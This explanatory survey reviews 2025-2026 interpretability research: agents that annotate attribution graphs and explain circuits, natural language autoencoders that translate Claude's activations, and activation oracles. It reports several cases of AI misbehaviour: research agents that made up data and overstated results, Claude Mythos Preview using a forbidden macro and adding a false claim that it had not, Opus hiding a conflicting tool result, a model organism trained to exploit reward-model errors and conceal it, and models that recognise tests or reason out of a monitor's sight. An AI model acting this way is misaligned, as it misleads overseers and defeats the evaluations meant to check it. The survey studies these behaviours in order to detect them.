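Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. A year later, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) had some success giving the task to a language model. GPT-5 mini described each feature based on texts that activated it, sorted the descriptions into groups, and then merged or corrected the groups.

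They tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For 97 of them, the procedure found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity raised it. Each graph cost about 5 cents to annotate, so a billion would cost about $50 million.

The questions were favourable test cases because everyone knew in advance which intermediate step to look for. Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another model pick the 10 most promising, and found two of those interesting. In one, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and the model continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence had not mentioned water, apparently because the model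 was preparing to name a river.

The procedure uses only the descriptions and the prompt, not the arrows, layers or positions in the text. Its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show how the model calculates. *ADAG* (2026) describes a way to group nodes by what drives them and which outputs they promote. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. They checked their labels with 44,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, as in the Texas swap, and the labelled groups did better than random ones.

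### An agent that runs its own experiments

People decide the steps of these procedures in advance, but an agent can choose its own experiments, as Goodfire's agents did when they wrote neuron descriptions. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) present another agent, HyVE, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* HyVE receives a circuit (the set of components that perform a particular task) and has to work out what each component does.

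One of its test networks reads a row of letters and calculates what share of them so far are "x". For the letters c, x, a, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE examines one component at a time, in three stages:

- **Observe.** The agent plans what to measure, writes Python code that records the component's activations, and runs it. In this case, the component's output differed between "x" and the other letters.
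- **Hypothesise.** It proposes that the component detects "x".
- **Validate.** It plans an intervention, such as copying the component's output for "x" to the position of another letter. If the hypothesis is right, doing this at "c" should change the network's output to 1, 1, 2/3, as if the row began with "x".

If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three times. If no hypothesis passes, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. Finally, the agent gives a person a report that categorizes and briefly describes each component, explains how information flows between the components, and describes the whole task.

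Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on 84 small networks built to follow known programs, so the researchers knew the correct role of all 163 components. They tested the agent with four different language models. At best, it put 79 percent of components in the right category and described 83 percent of tasks correctly. Its descriptions of single components were worse, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1.

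The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but had trouble testing them. In a sample that people rated, GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only 52 percent of its attempts to run code worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93 percent of the time but planned weaker tests. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones would presumably write fewer broken scripts.

A more worrying problem, which better code would not fix, is that an agent can describe a network's task correctly without intervening on the network. Grading only the descriptions would not reveal this. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the networks without HyVE's prescribed stages. With the same language model, it described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE, about 77 percent of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12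 it only observed the network, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE also did fairly well on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. Human judges rated eight of the ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven of the ten were wrong, often because the agent mistook a component that merely contained information about the answer for one that helped produce it.

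### Scribe, an agent in daily research

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes Scribe, an agent the company uses in its own research. Scribe works in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and comments. It can load a large model once and then run many short experiments, which a person can read through afterwards.

In an early trial, Goodfire gave Scribe the DNA model Evo 2, along with a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, which cells use to make proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had reported the same feature in their paper on Evo 2.

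Goodfire also found that its agents were biased towards positive results. When an agent could not download a data set, it might make up data and plot the trend it expected. Others presented weak results as a "meaningful signal", or accepted perfect accuracy that came from a bug. Goodfire now has other agents criticise the work, sometimes while the experiment is still running. Human checking is still the main bottleneck, because agents produce results faster than people can review them.

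The Evo 2 feature was easy to check because researchers had already found it. Most people who evaluate interpretability agents would like a reference answer like this, but using one also creates problems.

### Comparing agents with published analyses

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of six circuits with those in published human research. The largest circuit has 64 attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within each layer's attention. In the best-known task, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

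The agent received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. It could call tools to see which earlier words a head attends to, which next words a component's output makes more likely, and what happens when a component's activation is replaced with its activation from a different prompt. After each round of results, it wrote down several hypotheses and chose new experiments, often using prompts it had written itself. For example, it tested whether a head still worked when the characters were a company and a client instead of Mary and John. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged which published explanation each of the agent's descriptions matched.

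The agent came fairly close to the human analyses but did not match them consistently. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and explained them in one go without choosing any experiments, did about as well.

Haklay and colleagues then examined what the comparison was measuring and found three problems:

Some reference answers were incomplete or subjective. Researchers had described one attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks for contradicting the reference answer.

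Claude had memorised published research on the Mary and John circuit, and could list the circuit's components and what they do without running any experiments. The memorisation was hard to spot because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, seldom used the published terms, and still made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit.

Superficial cues in the task can reveal much of the answer. Given a task about which object is in which box, Claude guessed a procedure similar to the published one. Researchers have studied only a few kinds of circuit closely, so there are few plausible answers to choose from.

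To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results for the Mary and John circuit with shuffled ones:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Performance dropped considerably when the noise level α exceeded 0.7, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Less noise made little difference, perhaps because memory helped or because enough of the real pattern remained for the agent to recognise it.

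Comparing final answers also doesn't show how the agent reached them, so an agent that tests a hypothesis on ten new prompts gets no more credit than one that guesses correctly. Khan and colleagues avoid the problem of agents having memorised the papers by using networks with little-known circuits, but those circuits are much smaller and tidier than the ones in ordinary language models.

### Swapping components to test the groups

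Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their parameters should hardly change the model's output. They make two separate swaps for each pair of heads. One exchanges the parameters that determine where the heads look, and the other exchanges those that determine what they copy. The distance between the heads is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities:

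distance = ½ × (change after swapping where they look + change after swapping what they copy)

A silhouette score then measures how well the groups fit these distances. A head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer on average to another group than to its own.

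| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The test can detect when an agent has grouped dissimilar heads, and it can help people choose the best of several runs. In three of the five tasks, the agent's best run scored higher than the published groups. In four of the five, higher-scoring runs tended to agree more with the published groups.

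But the test does not score the descriptions, so an agent could correctly group five heads that copy names, label them "heads that detect verbs", and lose no points. It could also score well by remembering the published groups. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and it covers only attention heads.

### What people still check

The most important thing to look for in an agent's report is an intervention that could have proved the explanation wrong. The Claude Code results show that a correct description of the task doesn't guarantee that the agent made such an intervention. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers, because a report that lists only successes can look the same whether the agent tried one test or twenty.

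Reading every result is rarely practical. At 14 tool calls per component, a circuit of 64 heads produces about 900 results. Reviewers can read a random sample, as Barez and colleagues suggest for automated explanations in general, but they learn little from a sample of the agent's reports about what it passed over. In Patel and colleagues' search, people looked closely at 10 of 1,000 graphs, so they missed any interesting ones among the other 990.

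A second AI model can help with the reading. In one of Goodfire's examples, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude. But the second model may not be an independent check, because Claude and GPT-5 had both memorised the Mary and John circuit even though they come from different companies.

People can avoid much of this by choosing an intervention the agent has not tried and writing down what the agent's explanation predicts before they run it. For the Dallas question, they could pick a state that the agent's report doesn't mention, find its features and swap them in for the "Texas" features. They would only need to know that state's capital to judge the result.

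## Translating a model's internal states into English

A person who wants to know how a language model reached an answer could ask it, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It consists of ordinary sentences, so it is far easier to read than an attribution graph, but models depend on it less and less.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested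 earlier could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the better it reasons without writing, which is a reason to expect this ability to keep improving.

When questioned afterwards, the model may also work out a new answer from the whole conversation instead of reporting what it had registered at the time, and a deceptive model may lie. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give these as reasons for reading the activations themselves. At Anthropic, they trained copies of Claude to translate Claude's activations into English.

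### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model, which stays unchanged.

The researchers give the verbalizer a fixed instruction to describe an activation, and replace one token's list of numbers with that activation. In most experiments, the activation came from about two-thirds of the way through the target model's layers.

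The reconstructor sees only the explanation. It contains the target model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a last step that converts the list at the final token into an estimate of the original activation. Training minimises the error in this estimate:

loss = average of ‖original − rebuilt‖²

The double bars and the square mean that one takes the difference for each number in the list, squares it and adds up the results. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into a reconstruction score, the fraction of variance explained:

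score = 1 − loss / average of ‖original − mean activation‖²

Take two invented activations of only two numbers each. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5).

| Original | Rebuilt from the text | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The score is 1 − 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.6. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs for Claude scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text failed to convey 20 to 40 percent of the variance. The score doesn't measure whether the missing part was important.

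### Training on guesses, then on results

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. It needs training examples, but nobody knows the correct description of any activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a substitute task. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

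One of the passages describes a political purge in Korea in 1519 and breaks off partway through "Joseon", the dynasty's name. According to Claude's summary, the name needed completing, the passage was a formal historical chronicle, and the account was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting.

This warm start typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. But Claude never saw the activations. It guessed from the text what another model might be "thinking about", and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases into the explanations.

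The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and a program rewards the ones that work. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write the kinds of explanations that lead to smaller errors, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the explanations it receives. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by about the same amount.

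### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't reward an explanation for being true or legible. If the verbalizer wrote "banana" for every activation about Texas, and the reconstructor learned what "banana" stood for, the score would be excellent even though the explanation was useless. Šekrst and Geld object on similar grounds that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which an NLA that started out making implausible claims ended with nearly the same score as a normal one, 0.68 against 0.70.

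The verbalizers keep writing readable text mainly because they start out that way. In early runs without the warm start, some drifted into garbled text even as their scores improved. The researchers also added a standard reinforcement learning penalty for straying too far from the original way of writing. The finished explanations still have the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings. But writing quality declined steadily during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a private code.

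To check whether the explanations hid a code in the exact choice or order of words, the researchers reworded them, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes would have made the score collapse if the information had been stored that way. The score fell only slightly, and the gap did not widen as training went on. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the score a lot, but that also removes ordinary content.

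The verbalizer could also have copied out the passage instead of describing the activation, since the reconstructor could run the passage through its own layers and produce much the same activation. Explanations do sometimes quote the passage, but they can't reproduce all of it because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages were longer.

None of this makes the explanations informative, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested them on questions with known answers, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. Results improved during reinforcement learning for all three Claude models they studied, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent, so it already had nearly all of its ability on that test after the warm start on another model's guesses.

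### A rhyme, a language and a sum

When the researchers used an NLA explanation to account for something Claude had done, they looked for evidence from outside the NLA to check it. The strength of that evidence varies from case to case.

In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which someone saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Opus ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Opus had picked the rhyme before starting the line. To test this, the researchers edited the explanation. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor:

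change = activation rebuilt from the edited text − activation rebuilt from the original text

The subtraction cancels any errors the reconstructor makes in both versions. The researchers then scaled the difference and added it to Opus's real activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

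The intervention worked only about half the time. Some of the other lines made little sense, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Another possible explanation is that the edited text, which contained the word "mouse", simply made Opus more likely to say "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but Opus's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and altered the activation to match. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation,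 even though the edit didn't mention any number. But small changes to the prompt alter the behaviour itself, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The second case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. One message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different foreign language, the explanations mentioned that language well before Opus used it and hardly ever mentioned others.

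Opus seemed to treat the users, who wrote in English, as native speakers of another language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is better evidence than the rhyme in one respect, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. Retraining the model without them would test the link directly.

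In the third case, Opus had to use a tool to calculate a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that number. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while Opus was reading the question, and they outweighed the "ends in 92" features from the tool's result.

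The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. The attribution graph supports the arithmetic part of this account, but it does not show whether "deception" is a good word for what happened at that token.

### Signs that a model has recognised a test

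Developers test models in staged situations and hope that the models behave the same way in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Some models write that they suspect they are being tested, and an NLA might also find suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

One of Anthropic's tests presents the model with a scenario in which an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an explanation of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

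To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. Another model flagged the response if any of the explanations referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers also judged 186 explanations and agreed with the model on 97 percent of them.

More than 5 percent of responses were flagged on 10 of the 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, Opus never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the individual rates.

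| Where the responses came from | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test | 26% |
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic | 4% |
| Conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The 4 percent is only two sessions out of 50, and in both of them people were discussing how to design evaluations. The researchers used it as a rough level of background noise. With so few sessions, the true rate could easily be 1 percent or 10. The figure for claude.ai is more reassuring. If the judging model raised a false alarm on just one explanation in a thousand, about 5 percent of all responses would be flagged, because each response gets 50 chances:

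1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049

The researchers couldn't directly check whether Opus "believed" it was in a test, so they checked whether the measurement changed as expected when the tests became more realistic. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests. An exam-style chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

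The researchers also computed the difference between Opus's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a similar prompt that did not. On six tests, adding this difference to the activations raised the share of flagged responses, and subtracting it lowered the share. This shows that the verbalizer can detect a signal the researchers added, which is a weaker result than detecting one that arose on its own.

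The percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, so they don't estimate how strongly Opus suspected a test. Checking 200 tokens would presumably flag more responses. On the blackmail test, Opus wrote about its suspicions in more responses than the NLA flagged. These remarks took up a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, and the random sample mostly missed them. Even the explanations for tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it, so an NLA can miss something stated in plain English.

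The results also don't show that Opus behaved differently because it had recognised a test. Some flagged explanations only named SWE-bench, a public benchmark whose format a model could easily have seen in its training data. Recognising the format of a coding problem doesn't necessarily make a model write better code. To find out whether suspicion made Opus less likely to blackmail Kyle, researchers would have to weaken the suspicion and count how often Opus then blackmailed him.

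### An audit with and without the translator

A fairer test of an NLA's usefulness is whether it helps someone find a secret that the researchers know. For this test, they used a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden objective.

The organism's training data included documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper supposedly listed 52 errors common to all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. These included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the organism to exploit 47 of these supposed errors and to conceal that it was doing so. It therefore had dozens of odd habits with the single motive of pleasing its graders.

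An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind the organism's habits, not just list them. Its report had to establish that the organism knew the habits exploited known errors in reward models. Sonnet could talk to the organism and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the NLA and less than 3 percent without the NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found an explanation that labelled this an instance of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but nothing about the motive for including it.

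The NLA made success at least four times as likely, but agents still failed in more than five out of six attempts. It also did not help them find significantly more of the habits. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented paper, they did well without any translator. They searched for "reward model" and found the paper almost immediately. An NLA is therefore most useful when the data that would reveal the answer are missing or hard to find.

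The result is harder to interpret because another Claude model graded the reports, and because the researchers had added a clause to its instructions to give credit for evidence from inside the model. They added the clause because they thought an earlier version undervalued this evidence. They checked the revised grader against their own judgement of 22 reports before using it on the rest.

The other complication is that the verbalizer started as a copy of the organism, so its own parameters contained the secret. When it wrote about reward models, it may have been drawing on those parameters instead of the activation. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to learn the secret, but it should matter to someone who wants a faithful translation. However, an NLA trained on activations from a later layer often mentioned the organism's individual habits but never reward models. If the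 verbalizer's output came only from its parameters, the choice of layer should have made little difference. This result also means that an auditor could pick the wrong layer and miss the motive.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Unlike with an NLA's verbalizer, the user chooses what to ask about. Developers need training examples with known answers. They can create these by instructing the other model to do something, such as talk about quantum mechanics, and then train the oracle to identify the instruction from the activations.

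*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that, in early tests on models trained to keep a secret, oracles did better than every earlier method that looked inside the model. They also matched or beat the best methods that used only the model's text, on two of three tasks. But the best text method was very simple. The researchers began a user's message with "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

Later results give less reason to prefer an oracle to simpler tools. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) compared oracles trained for particular tasks with linear probes. A probe detects a single property by multiplying each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adding up the products. The oracles matched the probes but never clearly beat them. This test differs from the audit of the organism because a probe can only look for a property its developers thought of in advance. But the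 result shows that an answer in fluent English may contain no more information than one number from a method that needs much less computation.

It is also hard to tell whether an oracle's answer reflects anything about the target model's state beyond the text the model was processing. An activation usually contains enough information to recover much of the nearby text, so an oracle can infer its answer from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes this problem and reports that training on better conversations and using activations from several layers made the answers less vague and more accurate.

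Agents that use an oracle also need a way to decide which of its many answers to read first. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a tool that gives an auditing agent the oracle's answers for 50 prompts, with five answers for every token. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested whether an oracle's confidence could help pick out the right answers, in a task where the oracle had to name a secret word that never appeared in the text. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence at least 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An agent could therefore use confidence to rank a long list of answers, but not to establish that any one of them is right.

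The wording of a question can also affect an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10 percent. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass an electronic lock, it gave a confident but made-up reason involving memorable brand names. If a researcher asks whether the model has inferred that a user is Russian, an oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. It is better evidence when an NLA mentions Russian unprompted, and in the case of the foreign-language answers, nobody would have known to ask.

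### How much there is to read

An NLA writes around 500 tokens about each activation. Explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer at a single layer therefore produces about 375,000 words, which would take a person some 25 hours to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

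People therefore read a selection of the explanations, or have another model search and summarise them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another form of chunking, which shortens the task by averaging activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This makes long transcripts practical to read, but the reader can no longer see at which token something happened, which was the detail that mattered in the case of the wrong sum.

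Like neuron descriptions, the explanations describe what an activation contains at one point, but not how the model got from one point to the next. The researchers accept that NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers or what procedure a model follows, which is why they needed an attribution graph to find out how the model arrived at 491 rather than 492. The researchers also can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence in an explanation.

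An NLA may also miss a hidden trigger that other methods can detect, because the model may be unable to put the trigger into words.

### False claims in the explanations

Explanations often contain made-up details. The NLA's explanation of the couplet about the carrot quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt, but it correctly indicated that the couplet would mention a rabbit.

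Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the NLA for Opus 4.6 makes false claims about a text. They ran it on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify and check every claim about the text, though Haiku made some mistakes. A substantial share of the claims were false, but some claims were more reliable than others.

Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Like this one, most false claims were at least related to the text.

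Claims were also more likely to be true if they came up repeatedly. The researchers generated a separate explanation for each of the last ten tokens of a text, then counted how often a claim in the final explanation appeared in the earlier ones. Repetition is useful evidence, but the explanations are not independent. The same verbalizer produced all of them from activations that have much in common, so it could make the same mistake each time.

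Deleting a true claim from an explanation generally harmed the reconstructor's rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to settle whether a particular sentence is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though true claims helped more and the reconstruction score and the results on most other tests improved.

All these measurements concern claims about the text, which a reader can check against the text itself. People use an NLA to learn what the model is doing, and claims about that are much harder to check. During one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The explanations described that line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The macro and the false statement were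 visible in the code, but the intention appeared only in the explanations. A reader can't use a false-claim rate for Korean history to judge how far to believe that claim about intention.

Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming them by other methods before trusting them fully. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* goes further by training the verbalizer to avoid unsupported claims. Some of its tests check whether an NLA can reveal that the target model has made something up or that a misleading hint caused an error. Researchers can set up both situations themselves, so they can compare the explanation with what they set up instead of relying only on how plausible it sounds.

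## Whether readers can tell true translations from false ones

Anthropic counts an NLA's explanation as good if the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a false explanation can pass this test as easily as a true one.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Their example is an internal state that becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose an NLA's explanation lists those words and adds that the state is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstructor. The part about bad news describes what the state does, which is what a safety researcher wants to know.

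If that description adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed activation. An intervention would be more informative. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model's refusals blunter, but the description about social class gives no reason to expect that change.

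In Šekrst and Geld's terms, the reconstruction score measures whether an explanation is sufficient to recover a state, not whether it is faithful.

The best reply is that edits to explanations have changed a model's behaviour as predicted, as when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got Claude to end its line on "mouse" instead of "rabbit". Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptive words had some influence, but argue that the edit only shows that "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different activation. Claude's next line showed what that activation does. The score could not, because a wrong word that led to the same activation would have scored just as well.

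This answer is a valid objection to the score, but it involves conceding that an NLA makes interventions easy, because the reconstructor can turn any edited sentence into one. Šekrst and Geld recommend that researchers edit a claim about what a state does and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, they would mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they would add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model's behavior matches the claim.

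Some false claims would pass this test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs that Claude suspected a test when they made the test prompts more realistic. A state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way as a belief about being tested. Independent evidence is also hardest to find for hidden objectives and strategic deception, which are the main reasons for wanting a translator.

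### Picking the true account from a line-up

The example of a state that softens bad news is invented, so it can't show how often real explanations mislead people. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï tested whether readers can use an explanation to tell a true account from a false one.

Denamganaï took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a language model write a short, true account of one aspect of each, such as its topic or what the user asked for. The model then wrote up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims in each. If the user had asked about trademarks, a false version might mention copyright. Automatic checks removed false versions that the conversation might support.

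Each reader had to pick the true account from these candidates. The experiment used language models instead of human readers because it needed hundreds of judgements. Some models saw the NLA's explanation of a single activation from near the end of the conversation, and others saw the transcript up to that point.

The score is the share of false accounts that the reader ranks below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. But a line-up can give away its own answer, for example if the false accounts resemble one another. Denamganaï therefore repeated every test with evidence from the wrong conversation and used the result as a floor:

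gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For the target model Qwen2.5-7B, readers of the explanations scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, which is 12 percent of the way from the floor to a perfect score of 1. In an easier version of the test, the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only had to recognise the right conversation.

| Evidence (Qwen, 96 conversations) | Recognising the conversation | Picking the true account | Floor for the true account | Gain |
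|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12% |
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |

The explanations had enough information for readers to recognise a conversation, but not much to help them tell true details from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, with 93 conversations, readers of the explanations gained about 25 percent. When Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, readers of the transcript still gained 92 percent, while readers of Qwen's explanations gained 12.5 percent.

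Another kind of reader used the NLA's own reconstructor to turn the explanation and each account into activations, then chose the account whose activation was closest to the explanation's. On Qwen, this gained 18 percent with the original wording but only 2 percent with the paraphrase, so the reader had apparently recognised the wording rather than the facts.

The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair. The automatic checks included a judge that had read the transcript, so few false accounts remained that could fool a reader who had it. Each reader of explanations also saw only one explanation, while Anthropic advises looking for themes across many. An activation near the end of a long conversation may also no longer contain the difference between trademarks and copyright. A linear probe trained to recover the general content of a conversation from the activation gained 17 percent,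 or 5 percent with the paraphrase. Some of the missing detail may therefore have been absent from the activation or hard to extract from it.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that explanations can convey some details. They asked a language model questions about a text and gave it either the explanation of that text or the explanation of a very similar text with a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After a few hundred rounds of training, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as probable as the wrong explanation did. Many questions were about broad properties such as topic, tense or sentiment, which may be why the explanations did better here than in the line-ups.

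Lek and colleagues also checked the claims one by one. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75 percent of the claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation from an NLA for Qwen correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

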